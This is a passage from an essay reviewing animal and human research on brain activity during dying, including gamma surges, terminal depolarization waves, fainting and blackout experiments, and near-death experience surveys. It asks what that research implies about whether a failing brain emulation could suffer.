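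If dying rats experience anything unusual, it more likely happens earlier, during the fast activity. Jimo Borjigin's group at the University of Michigan made the best-known case for this. *Could a final surge in brain activity after death explain near-death experiences*, from Borjigin's lab, describes how the group implanted electrodes in nine rats and recorded from them awake, under anaesthesia, and after stopping their hearts. *Surge of neurophysiological coherence and connectivity in the dying brain* (2013) reports a surge of synchronised gamma rhythms within 30 seconds of cardiac arrest, before the EEG went flat. Fast activity exceeded its waking level, the gamma rhythms locked to slower ones, and directed connectivity between the front and back of the brain rose sharply. Researchers often treat these features as signs of conscious processing, and the group argued that a dying brain can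 produce signs of heightened consciousness.

Other experiments support parts of this. Charpier reports that in a 2015 study and in the Paris group's first experiments, suffocated rats also showed a surge across a wide range of gamma frequencies 10 to 35 seconds after the oxygen supply stopped. *What happens in the brain when we die* mentions earlier reports of gamma bursts in rodents after decapitation and after loss of blood flow.

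Greyson, Kelly and Dunseath, in *Surge of neurophysiological activity in the dying brain*, objected that it was misleading to call the rats "hyperaroused", because their brain activity after cardiac arrest was a tiny fraction of what it had been just before. Both descriptions can be true, since activity at a few frequencies can rise and become better coordinated while the rest collapses. Something similar happened in Paris, where the fast rhythms peaked while the surface signal as a whole was already weakening. Still, the objection makes the surge look more like activity persisting at a few frequencies during a general shutdown than like a brain working harder than ever.

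Lee and colleagues' results point the same way. They took 16 rats, let the anaesthetic wash out for three minutes and then cut off their air. The EEG kept its strength for 29 seconds, collapsed over the next five, and lingered near silence for 13 more. In those last seconds they found no increase in the strength of activity at the front of the brain. What did increase, in 15 of the 16 rats, was the coherence between its left and right sides, which they measured as

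$$C=\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} e^{i\theta(t)}\right|,$$

where $\theta(t)$ is the difference in phase between the two signals at moment $t$, and $N$ is the number of moments. If the two signals keep perfectly in step, $C$ is 1. If the difference wanders at random, it is close to 0. The strength of the signals doesn't enter into it.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the rise in coherence may reflect conscious processing, but it could also come from interference. Two electrodes that pick up the same outside signal will appear coherent, and that signal affects the measurement more when the brain's own activity is weaker. Lee and colleagues attribute most of the coherence in the next phase, after the EEG had gone silent, to interference from the heartbeat. The near-silent phase had more real brain activity, so interference may matter less there, but the result would be more convincing if that activity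 had been stronger.

Van Rijn and colleagues saw no surge at all. After decapitation, the strength of the rats' activity between 13 and 100 cycles a second fell smoothly, halving every 3.7 seconds:

$$P(t)=P_0\cdot 2^{-t/3.7}.$$

At that rate, only about 4% is left after 17 seconds. The result doesn't directly contradict the others, since an average over such a wide band could hide a burst at a few frequencies, and the group did not report coherence. But fast activity simply faded in these nine rats, the only ones in the four main rat experiments that were awake and drug-free when their blood supply stopped.

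The anaesthetized rats in the same experiment make the fast activity even harder to interpret. After decapitation, their EEG was almost as strong as that of the awake rats and faded at the same rate. Van Rijn and colleagues suggest that either this measure is a poor guide to consciousness or the cut was such a powerful stimulus that it briefly woke the anaesthetized animals. The first explanation seems more likely. *A review of methods used to kill laboratory rodents* similarly argues against researchers who treat fast activity after decapitation as a sign of pain, because REM sleep produces it too.

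Two other observations are reasons to be cautious about interpreting the surge as heightened awareness. Crayfish nerve cells poisoned with cyanide or deprived of oxygen also fire faster for the first few minutes before they stop. So at least part of the speeding-up doesn't require a cortex, and it may be what many neurons do when their metabolism fails. In hens breathing argon, the EEG grew stronger about ten seconds after the oxygen ran out, which was also when the birds lost their posture. A slumping bird may still be conscious, but it hardly looks more aware than usual. Charpier thinks consciousness probably disappears before the EEG goes flat, but acknowledges that nobody knows exactly when.

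### What the animals cannot show

Researchers can't find out what a rat's last half minute feels like, or whether it feels like anything. Greyson, Kelly and Dunseath made this their first objection to the Michigan study, and no later experiment has resolved it. The rats' behavior is little help. Lee and colleagues and the Paris group both paralysed their rats, so a frightened animal could not have struggled. The decapitated rats made chewing movements about once a second for some 15 seconds, but the anaesthetized ones did too, so the chewing isn't evidence of feeling.

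Some estimates of how quickly an animal loses consciousness rest partly on an assumption. Van Rijn and colleagues concluded that a decapitated rat is unconscious within three or four seconds. They noted that sleeping rats keep 78% of their waking fast activity, and assumed that a rat whose fast activity has fallen to 50% must be unconscious. That assumption is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it.

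It is harder still to tell whether an experience would be unpleasant, which is the third condition for distress. Gamma rhythms accompany many kinds of mental activity, and their frequency and coherence don't distinguish terror from calm, so the experiments leave this condition entirely open. For the second condition, that the activity supports experience at all, the experiments mostly narrow down when experience could occur. It could occur for some seconds before the EEG goes flat, but probably not during the wave.

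The physiology probably carries over to people. Mahon (2024), in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, concludes that mammals share much the same cortical neuron types and circuits, and that their brains therefore show very similar rhythms in health and disease. *Surge of neurophysiological coupling and connectivity of gamma oscillations* reports a gamma surge in two of four patients after doctors withdrew their ventilators.

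## Recordings from patients as they died

Researchers can't ethically cut off a healthy person's oxygen to record how the brain fails, so nearly all recordings of dying human brains come from intensive care. Some patients there already have electrodes on or inside their heads when their doctors and families agree to stop treatment. Most of the patients recorded this way already had serious brain damage, and many were in a coma, so their recordings are harder to interpret than those from the rats, whose brains were healthy until the experiment began.

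### The wave in human cortex

*Terminal Spreading Depolarization and Electrical Silence in Death of Human Cerebral Cortex* (Dreier, Major and colleagues, 2018) was the first paper to document the terminal wave in people. Of the nine patients, three had a burst aneurysm, one had a massive stroke, and five had severe head injuries. Surgeons had laid a strip of six electrodes on the cortex of the aneurysm and stroke patients, and had inserted a thin probe with eight electrodes into the frontal lobe of those with head injuries. The amplifiers preserved the wave's very slow voltage changes, which ordinary EEG equipment filters out.

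After doctors removed the breathing tube, the patients' circulation took between 16 and 101 minutes to fail. In eight of the nine patients, the cortex went silent under all the electrodes at once when the brain's blood flow had fallen to roughly a sixth of its earlier level. In the ninth, a barbiturate had silenced the cortex hours before.

The wave began a median of 3.9 minutes after the final fall in blood flow, and between 13 and 266 seconds after the silence. In six patients it clearly travelled from one electrode to the next. In two the spread was harder to make out, and in one the recording ended too soon to show a wave. The silence therefore usually comes before the wave in people, as it does in rats, so people probably don't feel the wave either.

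Two of the nine patients fit this pattern less closely. One was a 78-year-old woman with bleeding in both frontal lobes. Her wave began seven minutes before her circulation stopped, while her cortex was still active, and it silenced the first tissue it crossed. The loss of blood flow then silenced the rest while the wave was still travelling. Dreier and colleagues suspect that the wave started at the edge of the old bleed and became terminal only because the circulation failed before the neurons could recharge.

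This woman's cortex was not yet silent when the wave began, so the argument that nobody could feel the wave doesn't apply to her. In principle she might have noticed it, as people notice a migraine aura. But according to *Migraine aura, a predictor of near-death experiences in a crowdsourced study*, people notice an aura only if the wave passes through an "eloquent" region, one where a disturbance produces symptoms. Nobody knows whether this wave did, or whether she was conscious enough to notice it.

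The other exception was a 29-year-old man with a gunshot wound. The pressure inside his skull rose so high that it cut off the brain's blood supply. His cortex went silent, and the wave followed, more than three hours before the doctors removed his breathing tube and his circulation stopped.

For an emulation, these exceptions are more informative than the rule, because one part of a degraded run may fail well before the others. A disturbance that starts in the failed part could then spread through parts that are still working normally, as it did in the woman with the frontal bleeds.

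### Surges at the bedside

Dreier and colleagues did not report gamma rhythms separately, so their recordings can't show whether people have the burst of fast activity that some dying rats have. The first hints of such a burst in people came from monitors that anaesthetists use to judge how deeply unconscious a patient is. These monitors reduce the EEG to a score from about 0 for a flat recording to 100 for wide awake.

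*The gamma-band activity model of the near-death experience* (Shaw, Michael and colleagues, 2024) reviews these early reports. In 2009, Chawla and colleagues described seven terminally ill patients whose scores jumped for 30 to 80 seconds just after their blood pressure disappeared. A year later, Auyong and colleagues described three patients whose scores roughly doubled within minutes of the withdrawal of life support, peaking at 95, 84 and 83. A score above 90 normally suggests that a patient can respond at least a little. In 2017, Chawla's group reported on 35 more patients. Almost half of those who were not already brain-dead had a surge, while none of the brain-dead patients did.

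These scores are weak evidence of a gamma surge. In Chawla's first series, the underlying EEG was available for only one of the seven patients. That EEG contained gamma rhythms, but nobody can check whether the other six patients had them too.

*Enhanced Interplay of Neuronal Coherence and Coupling in the Dying Human Brain* (Vicente, Rizzuto and colleagues, 2022) reports a full 16-electrode EEG, though from only one patient. He was 87, and a fall had caused bleeding over both sides of his brain. Surgeons drained the left side. Two days later he got worse, and doctors connected an EEG, which showed at least 12 seizures. Activity then collapsed over the left half of his brain, and later over the right. His heart stopped about 26 seconds after that. He had a do-not-resuscitate order, so the staff did not try to restart his heart.

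The group compared four 30-second windows. Delta waves are the slowest rhythms, here 0.5 to 5 cycles a second, and the gamma figures cover 30 to 60 cycles a second.

| Window | Delta power (µV²) | Gamma power (µV²) | Gamma as share of total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a seizure | 3.07 | 0.058 | 1.4% |
| Left side suppressed | 1.80 | 0.051 | 2.6% |
| Both sides suppressed, just before the arrest | 1.97 | 0.140 | 5.6% |
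| After the arrest | 0.84 | 0.019 | 2.3% |

Gamma power more than doubled just before the heart stopped. After the arrest it was a third of its level in the first window, but its share of total power was higher because the slow waves had shrunk even more. Vicente and colleagues correctly describe this as an increase in relative gamma power, but the description is easy to misread. An operator who tracked only the proportions of different rhythms in a failing emulation could similarly mistake a general collapse for a burst of activity.

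Even the time of the arrest is disputed. As Shaw and colleagues report, Bruce Greyson, Pim van Lommel and Peter Fenwick pointed out that the man's heart still showed electrical activity after it had supposedly stopped.

The most detailed evidence comes from Borjigin's group in Michigan, which had earlier found the surge in rats. In *Surge of neurophysiological coupling and connectivity of gamma oscillations in the dying human brain* (2023), Xu, Mihaylova and colleagues searched the records of a neurological intensive care unit for patients who had died while connected to an EEG, and found four. Three had brain damage from an earlier cardiac arrest, and one had a large brain bleed. All four were comatose, with scores of 3 or 4 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 to 15.

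In two of the four patients, gamma power rose within seconds of the removal of the ventilator, while the heart was still beating. The increases ranged from 2-fold to 391-fold across four regions: the lower side of the frontal lobe and the area that handles touch, each on both sides of the brain. A ratio as large as 391 can reflect a very low starting point, and in one of the patients the touch areas had been nearly inactive beforehand.

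During the surge, fast activity also became more coherent around the junctions of the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes, towards the back of the brain. Activity in one part of this zone better predicted what another part would do next, which researchers treat as a sign that signals are passing between them. When the heart began to slow, similar links strengthened between this zone and the frontal lobe on the opposite side.

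The lower frontal regions had the largest rises in gamma power, but their fastest gamma rhythms had very little connection with the rest of the cortex. So the huge power ratios and the evidence of communication come largely from different brain regions.

The other two patients had no rise in gamma power. Their hearts also didn't speed up when the ventilator came off, unlike those of the two patients with a surge. Xu and colleagues suggest that the surge may require a working autonomic nervous system, the network that controls heartbeat and other automatic functions. The data fit this explanation, but with only two patients in each group, they would fit many other differences between the groups just as well.

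### Patients without a surge

Larger groups of patients mostly show a decline in brain activity. In *Electrocerebral Signature of Cardiac Death*, Matory, Alkhachroum and colleagues (2021) reviewed the EEGs of 19 people who died of cardiac arrest in intensive care. In 11 of them, some brain activity continued after the estimated end of blood flow to the brain. But across the group, the strength and coherence of the EEG fell after that point.

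For *Cerebral cortical activity after withdrawal of life-sustaining measures in critically ill patients* (2022), Gofton, Norton and colleagues planned their recordings in advance. They screened 140 patients but got usable data from only eight. The strength and coherence of the EEG fell steadily after life support was withdrawn, and the EEG stopped a median of 78 seconds before circulation did. The timing varied widely, and in some patients the EEG continued for a couple of minutes after circulation stopped.

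A short burst at a few frequencies could easily be missed in figures for the whole EEG. Fotedar, Praditukrit and Singh tested for this more directly in *EEG of the Dying Brain*. They examined EEGs from seven dying patients without knowing when staff had withdrawn each ventilator, so they could not unconsciously look harder at that moment. They saw no increase in faster frequencies in any patient.

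If half of all dying patients had a detectable surge, roughly the proportion in Xu and colleagues' patients and in Chawla's larger series, the chance of finding none in seven would be

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^7=\tfrac{1}{128},$$

or less than 1%. So surges are probably rarer than that, or these seven patients were unusual, or the methods differ in what they detect. The patients may well have been unusual. All seven spent time in burst suppression, in which the EEG alternates between bursts and near-silence, for a median of five hours. Brains in that condition may no longer be able to produce a surge.

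Another negative result comes from electrodes inside the skull, which pick up much less interference from muscles. *Intracranial electrophysiological investigation during cardiac arrest* describes a patient with epilepsy whose brain swelled fatally. Before the heart stopped, activity in the area where the seizures began shifted from above 30 cycles a second to below 14, the opposite of a gamma surge. Connectivity across the brain disappeared abruptly after the arrest.

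A rise in fast activity need not even be a rhythm. Brain recordings usually contain less power at higher frequencies, and the background falls off roughly as

$$P(f)=\frac{A}{f^{\chi}},$$

where $f$ is the frequency, $A$ sets the overall strength, and $\chi$ sets how steeply the power falls. If $\chi$ is 2, the background has a hundredth as much power at 40 cycles a second as at 4. If $\chi$ drops to 1, it has a tenth as much. Fast activity has become ten times stronger relative to slow activity, although no group of neurons has started to beat at 40 cycles a second. Xu and colleagues and Vicente and colleagues both measured power in fixed frequency bands, which doesn't separate a true rhythm from a change in the background.

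Zinn, Dragovic and colleagues (2025), in *Parametrization of the dying brain*, did separate them, in a comatose patient without major damage to the cortex. They recorded the last hour of activity over the front of the brain. Fast activity changed, but the background changed more. When they compared the recording with EEGs of people who were awake, asleep or under anaesthesia, it resembled REM sleep more than any other state, though they describe it as fundamentally unique. The resemblance is intriguing because people have many of their most vivid dreams in REM sleep, but a recording can resemble REM sleep more than the other states and still differ from it considerably.

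### From gamma to experience

Xu and colleagues' argument for experience depends mainly on where the activity occurred. According to one leading theory, the "hot zone" at the back of the brain is essential to conscious perception. In sleeping volunteers, fast activity in this region predicts what they later say they dreamed. In people with epilepsy, stimulating part of it can produce the feeling of leaving one's body. Long-range gamma coupling also accompanies perception and memory in healthy people. If a dying brain shows the same activity in the same place, perhaps it has an experience too.

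They say that the activity is suggestive of conscious processing but doesn't demonstrate it, and they accept that the surge may be a by-product or a symptom of disease. Vicente and colleagues speculate that the activity might support a final replay of memories.

The argument needs more than evidence that gamma accompanies consciousness. It also needs gamma to be less common *without* consciousness. If $E$ means that a patient has an experience and $G$ means that the EEG shows a surge, then by Bayes' theorem

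$$\frac{P(E\mid G)}{P(\text{not }E\mid G)}=\frac{P(G\mid E)}{P(G\mid \text{not }E)}\times\frac{P(E)}{P(\text{not }E)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the strength of the evidence. If surges are about as likely in dying brains that feel nothing as in those that feel something, the fraction is close to 1, and a surge should hardly change anyone's mind.

For gamma power alone, it may well be close to 1. Shaw and colleagues point out that in the original Michigan experiment, the rats had about as much absolute gamma power under anaesthesia as when they were awake. This is weaker evidence against gamma power as a sign of experience than it looks, because the anaesthetic included ketamine, which can cause vivid hallucinations in people, so some of the "unconscious" rats might have been experiencing something. The location and coupling that Xu and colleagues emphasise are probably better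 evidence than power. But nobody knows how often the same pattern occurs in a dying brain that has no experience.

Studies of drugs that cause visions have not settled the matter either. The neuroscientist Christof Koch suggested that if gamma underlies mystical states, a psychedelic drug that produces similar states should also raise it. Shaw and colleagues cite a study of the drug DMT in which slow rhythms dominated and most faster ones weakened, but they also cite later analyses that found more gamma under DMT.

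Muscles could also be the source, since they produce electrical signals in the same frequency range. In one experiment that Shaw and colleagues describe, researchers temporarily paralysed two volunteers, and gamma power at the scalp fell by a factor of 10 to 200, so most of what had looked like fast brain activity in these men came from muscle.

Xu and colleagues checked for muscle activity and found some. In one patient, movement while staff removed the breathing tube accounted for part of the increase. In the other, they separated the EEG into its likely sources and found muscle signals at two frontal electrodes. Removing those signals made the surge smaller but did not eliminate it, and the rise in coherence at the back of the brain did not change. Shaw and colleagues, who reject the link between gamma and near-death experiences, also doubt that muscle activity explains the surge. Muscle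 activity probably exaggerated the surges in these patients without creating them.

Seizures are harder to dismiss. Of Xu and colleagues' two patients with a surge, one had had seizures only during her pregnancies, and the other had gone into status epilepticus, a prolonged seizure, the day before her final cardiac arrest. Vicente and colleagues' patient had had at least 12 seizures. So all three patients whose full EEGs showed a surge had had seizures, while the two patients in the Michigan series without a surge had no recorded history of seizures. Very fast rhythms that rise and fall in time with slower ones are also a known sign of epilepsy.

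A specialist found no seizures in the last hours of the Michigan patients' recordings, but scalp electrodes can miss seizures that are small or deep. If hidden seizures caused the surges, that would undermine the idea that a surge is a normal part of dying. It wouldn't rule out experience, since smaller seizures can cause hallucinations.

Shaw and colleagues propose a source deeper in the brain. The amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, produces bursts at around 40 cycles a second, which they think could spread passively through the tissue and appear at the surface once the cortex has become quiet. Recordings from the surface electrodes would then look coherent because the electrodes were picking up the same source, as can happen with interference from the heartbeat.

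Shaw and colleagues' main evidence for a single deep source is a 1984 experiment in which Soviet physiologists stopped and restarted the hearts of anaesthetized dogs. Rhythmic bursts appeared in the amygdala and, much more weakly, across the cortex. Destroying the amygdala made the bursts in the cortex shrink or vanish. But the bursts began about half an hour after resuscitation, not as the animals were dying, and they were much slower than gamma. Shaw and colleagues attribute the slowness partly to the ether the dogs had breathed, which is possible but speculative. A single deep source is also hard to reconcile with Xu and colleagues' finding that coherence was much higher between some regions than others.

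An emulation would remove several of these uncertainties. It would have no scalp muscles unless someone simulated them, and an operator could read the voltage of every neuron instead of inferring the sources of activity from a few electrodes. The operator would still have to judge whether the activity involved any experience. The human recordings can't be used to check that judgment independently, because every patient with a documented gamma surge died before they could report whether they had experienced anything.

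### Pleasant or painful

Even if the surge involves experience, that experience could be pleasant, painful or neither. In Xu and colleagues' two patients, the areas that handle touch were among the first to react. The group connects this with the part of the brainstem that controls breathing, and the patients' hearts sped up at the same time. One could read these signs as the panic of suffocation. But the surge also reached regions involved in vision and memory, which could equally suggest that the patients saw a bright light or a familiar face.

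*The dying-moment dream hypothesis* (2026) proposes that both heaven and hell may be the brain's final dream, and cites the human gamma recordings as support for organised activity near death. The recordings cannot show which dream a patient would have, so they leave the interpretation largely open.

Tracing a surge to the amygdala would not show whether the patient was distressed either. Fear, pain and stress can all trigger the amygdala's fast bursts, but so can learning, anticipation and noise. To count as evidence of distress, a surge would have to be more common in unpleasant experiences than in pleasant ones, and nobody has shown that it is. The recordings therefore give no evidence about whether dying patients suffer during a surge.

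Gofton, Dhanani and Meade's *The Neurologic Physiology after Removal of Therapy (NeuPaRT) study* (2023) sets out the plan for the largest study under way, which is to record patients in several hospitals after the withdrawal of life support. In January 2026, DecenTrialz's *Neurologic Physiology After Removal of Therapy (NeuPaRT)* still listed it as recruiting, with a target of 158 participants at five sites. Syfrah's listing gives a completion date of March 2027. The study should give a much better estimate of when brain activity stops relative to the heartbeat, and perhaps of how common surges are. But it follows people who die, so researchers can't ask them afterwards what they remembered. Michigan Medicine's *Evidence of conscious-like activity in the dying brain* calls for large studies that include patients who could be asked, because they survived a cardiac arrest while connected to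 an EEG.

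## Reports from people whose brains stopped and recovered

Some people have lost the blood supply to their brains for seconds or minutes and then recovered, and researchers have asked them what they noticed.

### A few seconds without blood

During the Second World War, pilots sometimes blacked out during steep dives because too little blood reached their brains. To study these blackouts, Rossen, Kabat and Anderson cut off blood flow to subjects' brains, as they reported in *Acute Arrest of Cerebral Circulation in Man* (1942). They built a leather collar with an inflatable bladder that squeezed the neck, reaching 600 millimetres of mercury, several times normal blood pressure, within an eighth of a second. The subject and the researcher each held a switch, and either could deflate the collar by letting go.

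The researchers first tested themselves and their associates, then men in a Minnesota prison and a reformatory. In all, they ran 341 tests on 129 healthy men in their early twenties. The men lost consciousness after 4 to 10 seconds and regained it 3 to 11.5 seconds after the blood returned.

The men lost their faculties in stages. Several seconds before the blackout, about half of them felt numbness, tingling or shooting pains, mostly in the hands, arms, head and face. For many, vision blurred and narrowed rapidly, sometimes with streaks or twinkling lights. In the last half second to a second, their eyes stopped following the examiner's finger. They said afterwards that they could still see but could not move their eyes, and some remembered being aware of events while unable to move at all.

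These reports are unusually good evidence because the examiner saw the men's eyes stop moving, so their memory of it must date from the shutdown, not the recovery. The men had an experience for a second or so while their brains were failing, which means that at least the first two conditions for a distressing terminal state can hold in a person.

It is less clear how unpleasant the experience was. One man felt a pain like an electric shock and let go of the switch. Another blacked out uneventfully twice, but on his third trial he felt as if someone had hit him on the head, which he compared to being knocked out in a fight. He had a brief seizure, then repeatedly came round and fainted again, but seemed well within an hour. Yet several prisoners volunteered repeatedly, some as many as nine times. That suggests most blackouts were bearable, although prisoners may volunteer for other reasons,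 out of patriotism or boredom, for example.

By today's standards the study was unethical. Prisoners cannot easily refuse, and the team also tested patients at a state hospital. The National Dysautonomia Research Foundation, a patient group, defended the work in 2007, pointing out that the researchers had done animal studies, tried the collar on themselves and told the prisoners what to expect, and that research on prisoners was common and widely accepted at the time of the study. This is a reasonable defence of the prison tests by the standards of that time, but a much weaker defence of the tests on hospital patients.

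### Fainting on purpose

Fainting also reduces blood flow to the brain, though usually less abruptly. Lempert, Bauer and Schmidt (1994), in *Syncope*, asked 59 healthy students to make themselves faint onto a foam mat. The students squatted and breathed hard for 20 seconds, stood up quickly, and then strained for 10 seconds as if trying to breathe out with the throat closed. Forty-two of them fainted completely, for 12 seconds on average, and the researchers interviewed them as soon as they regained consciousness.

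Sixty percent of those who fainted hallucinated. Some saw only a grey haze or coloured patches, while others saw familiar places and people, and four felt that they had left their bodies. About a third also heard things, such as roaring noises or voices, but never intelligible speech. Seventeen percent called fainting a negative experience because they had felt helpless and disoriented. The rest were neutral or positive, and many described weightlessness, detachment and peace.

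The faints looked far worse on video than the students' descriptions suggested. Of those who fainted completely, 90% had muscle jerks and 40% moaned. Lempert and colleagues suspect that the jerks come from the medulla, at the base of the brain. When blood stops flowing to an animal's brain, the cortex goes quiet after 10 to 12 seconds, but part of the medulla stays active for up to 40. An emulation with a simulated body might also jerk and moan as it failed, and an operator could easily mistake this for agony.

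Another 13 students fell without completely losing consciousness. They remembered the fall, but felt disoriented and could not control their movements properly. Lempert and colleagues do not report how unpleasant these students found it. But among the students who did lose consciousness completely, the minority who disliked the experience complained of helplessness and disorientation, so a partial failure that leaves awareness intact may well be worse than a complete one.

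PsyPost's *Scientists use fainting to uncover new insights into the neuroscience of consciousness* describes a newer experiment in which the neuroscientist Charlotte Martial's group in Belgium recorded volunteers' EEGs as they fainted. Over a third of the volunteers reported vivid, dream-like episodes, some of them euphoric. In *A neuroscientific model of near-death experiences* (2025), Martial, Fritz and colleagues add that richer experiences went with stronger activity in the slow theta and delta rhythms. Researchers looking for experience in dying patients have concentrated on gamma. If slow rhythms can accompany vivid experiences, a patient without a gamma surge may also have had a vivid experience.

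All of these volunteers were healthy and expected to wake up within seconds. Someone who faints without knowing why has much more reason to be afraid.

### Memories of cardiac arrest

When the heart stops, the brain may go without enough blood for many minutes. Some survivors later describe a near-death experience, a vivid episode in which they may see a bright light, pass through a tunnel, leave their body or feel deep peace.

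*Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* (Ross, Jan and colleagues, 2025) summarises two large studies, AWARE and AWARE-II, that looked for such memories in people whose hearts had stopped. AWARE covered 2,060 cardiac arrests in hospital, and its researchers interviewed 140 survivors. Of these, 39% felt they had been aware of something but could not recall any events, 9% had had a near-death experience, and 2% described seeing and hearing their own resuscitation. *Migraine aura, a predictor of near-death experiences in a crowdsourced study* quotes a broader count, in which 46% had memories of some kind.

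AWARE-II enrolled 567 patients, and only 53 survived. Of the survivors researchers could interview, 39% again had a sense of awareness without specific memories, and 21% had had a near-death experience. With so few people, the difference between 9% and 21% may be chance. Martial and colleagues put the rate of near-death experiences at 10 to 23% after cardiac arrest, 15% after a long stay in intensive care and 3% after a serious head injury.

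One AWARE patient was apparently aware when researchers did not expect the brain to be working. However, Martial and colleagues say that no study has yet tested such perceptions rigorously enough to confirm that they match real events. Resuscitation also pushes some blood to the brain. Ross's group had earlier recorded delta waves in patients during chest compressions, so a patient whose heart has stopped may still have a partly working brain.

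### How many of these experiences are distressing

Estimates of how often near-death experiences are distressing range from almost never to about half, and depend heavily on how researchers ask. According to the migraine survey, most earlier studies found the experiences to be almost always peaceful. The survey covered 1,037 people recruited online, and those who reported a near-death experience rated it as pleasant, neutral or unpleasant. A standard questionnaire, the Greyson scale, confirmed 81 of the experiences. Excluding the neutral ones, 49% were pleasant and 51% unpleasant, which implies that about 30 of the 81 (37%) were unpleasant.

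The Greyson scale favours pleasant experiences. It lists 16 features, each worth up to two points, and an experience counts as near-death if it scores at least 7. Three of the features are peace, joy and a sense of harmony with the universe, but none of the 16 is fear or horror. A blissful experience can therefore get six of the seven points it needs from pleasant feelings alone, while a terrifying one needs all seven from other features, such as a bright light or a feeling of leaving the body.

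Another 205 people in the survey said they had had a near-death experience but scored below the threshold of 7. Among those who did not call it neutral, 13% found it pleasant and 87% found it unpleasant. Excluding these people is correct when estimating how often near-death experiences, as researchers define them, are distressing. But their accounts are relevant to whether a failing brain can suffer, because an experience doesn't need to be mystical to be distressing.

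Much of this distress probably came from the danger rather than from the brain failing. One man in the survey described his throat closing until he began to black out. He was afraid at first, then felt a great sense of peace and accepted that he would die. Of the 286 people who claimed an experience, 42% said the situation had only *felt* life-threatening. We therefore can't use these figures to estimate how often a failing emulation would suffer, especially one that did not know it was failing.

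Martial and colleagues sort distressing near-death experiences into three kinds. In the most common, people see the usual lights, tunnels or figures but find them terrifying. In another, they find themselves in something like hell. In the least common, they feel alone or nonexistent in an eternal void. Feeling surrounded by nothing is still an experience, so an emulation could have it only while running, not while switched off.

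### A chemical model, and a difficulty for it

In 2025, Martial and colleagues proposed a model to explain why near-death experiences are so vivid and so often calm. In their model, the brain's oxygen supply fails first. As ATP then runs low, carbon dioxide accumulates and makes the brain more acidic. The acidity opens channels that let sodium into neurons, which excites them and makes them release large amounts of neurotransmitter.

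Cells need ATP to clear away many of these transmitters, so without it the transmitters build up. In suffocated rats, serotonin rose to between 100 and 200 times its normal level, and dopamine rose more than sevenfold within a minute. In the model, serotonin calms the person through one type of receptor and causes visions through another, which psychedelic drugs such as LSD also activate. Endorphins, the brain's own opioids, and GABA, its main inhibitory transmitter, add to the calm. Dopamine makes the visions seem more real than ordinary life, and noradrenaline helps the person remember them.

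Martial and colleagues think these responses may have evolved from playing dead, which helps some animals survive an attack. They also suggest why some experiences are horrible. For example, serotonin might act differently on its two main receptors, or the stress might overwhelm the endorphins.

Several parts of this are plausible. In a placebo-controlled study, the psychedelic drug DMT, which acts on the second type of serotonin receptor, produced experiences that overlapped substantially with near-death experiences. But people in no physical danger also have very similar experiences, and Martial and colleagues themselves say these seem to be about as common. A near miss in traffic, for example, doesn't starve the brain of oxygen. Martial and colleagues reply that the brain may respond to a threat it merely perceives. That is reasonable, but it means that these experiences don't require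 oxygen loss, which makes the measurements in suffocated rats less relevant.

The model is also untested as a whole. Martial and colleagues acknowledge they don't know which of its processes are necessary or sufficient for a near-death experience. To test it properly, researchers would have to measure the transmitters in people who later described what they experienced.

If the model is right, the peace that many survivors describe depends on particular chemicals that an emulation might not include, so it should not reassure anyone about emulations. Current models of the fly brain and the mouse cortex leave out most of these chemicals. A more complete emulation that also left them out might go through the confusion of a failing brain without the calm.

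### Stopping a cold brain during surgery

Surgeons come closest to pausing a human brain when they repair the aorta near the heart. In a procedure called deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, they anaesthetize the patient, cool the body to around 20 °C and stop the circulation. The cold greatly reduces the brain's need for oxygen. After the repair, they restart the circulation and warm the patient.

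Ross and colleagues tested whether they could look for awareness during this procedure. They enrolled 36 patients, put headphones on them and set up a tablet computer to show a picture. The headphones played the words "apple, pear, banana" every five minutes, starting five minutes after the circulation stopped. The tablet ran properly for only 29 patients, and only nine produced a usable EEG.

In eight of those nine, the EEG was already flat before the circulation stopped. A cold, anaesthetized brain therefore seems largely to skip the bursts of activity that come with oxygen loss at body temperature, which makes it a better comparison for a controlled halt than cardiac arrest. Three patients did show delta waves while their circulation was stopped, which Ross and colleagues treat as a possible sign of consciousness. But the sensors covered only the forehead, and three of the nine recordings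 contained interference. People also produce delta waves in deep sleep, often without reporting any experience when woken.

The team interviewed 35 patients, typically six days after surgery. None remembered the picture or the words. When asked to name three fruits at random, three patients named the right ones, but Ross and colleagues accept that this may have been luck because the fruits are so common. A comparison group who had never heard the words would show how many people name them anyway.

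Three patients remembered something else, but nobody described feeling their brain shut down. One recalled a conversation with God about whether to go to the good place or the bad place. Another remembered being annoyed by people shouting in Australian accents. A third described being frightened by someone endlessly repeating the same thing, and pointed to a spot outside the intensive care room, so that memory, at least, probably came from after the operation.

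Anaesthetics can prevent people from forming memories, so the interviews alone can't show that the patients felt nothing. The flat EEGs are better evidence. Researchers also can't use this procedure to separate the effect of stopping the brain from the effect of the anaesthetic, and the same problem would arise if an operator sedated an emulation before halting it.

### A depolarizing wave in people who are awake

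Researchers believe that a harmless spreading depolarization causes migraine aura. The depolarization crosses the cortex at roughly 2 to 9 millimetres a minute, while the person is awake and can describe what they experience.

In the migraine survey, 254 people had symptoms that counted as an aura. Of these, 91% had seen things such as spots, flashing lights or zigzag lines. About a quarter had felt numbness or tingling, 19% had had weakness in part of the body, and 8% had had trouble speaking. An aura can be alarming, especially to someone who doesn't know what it is, but these symptoms are not in themselves painful. (The headache is a separate symptom of migraine.)

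This is surprisingly mild for an event in which the neurons lose nearly all the energy stored in their charge and the tissue uses up about half its ATP. People probably notice the silencing of normal activity that comes with the wave, rather than the wave itself. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that the most violent event in a failing emulation's data is the worst experience. If a disturbance spread slowly through an otherwise working emulation, an aura might be a better guide to how it felt than a cardiac arrest.

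The survey also found that near-death experiences were more common in people who had had an aura. Of the 254 with aura, 33 had had a confirmed near-death experience, compared with 48 of the 783 without. The odds ratio, which compares the odds in the two groups, is

$$\frac{33/221}{48/735}\approx 2.29.$$

One explanation is that the same people are prone to both. The survey's organisers cautiously suggest another, that the terminal wave might produce lights and tunnels like those of an aura. They think people prone to aura may be more likely to have the wave while their cortex is still active, as happened to the woman with bleeding in both frontal lobes.

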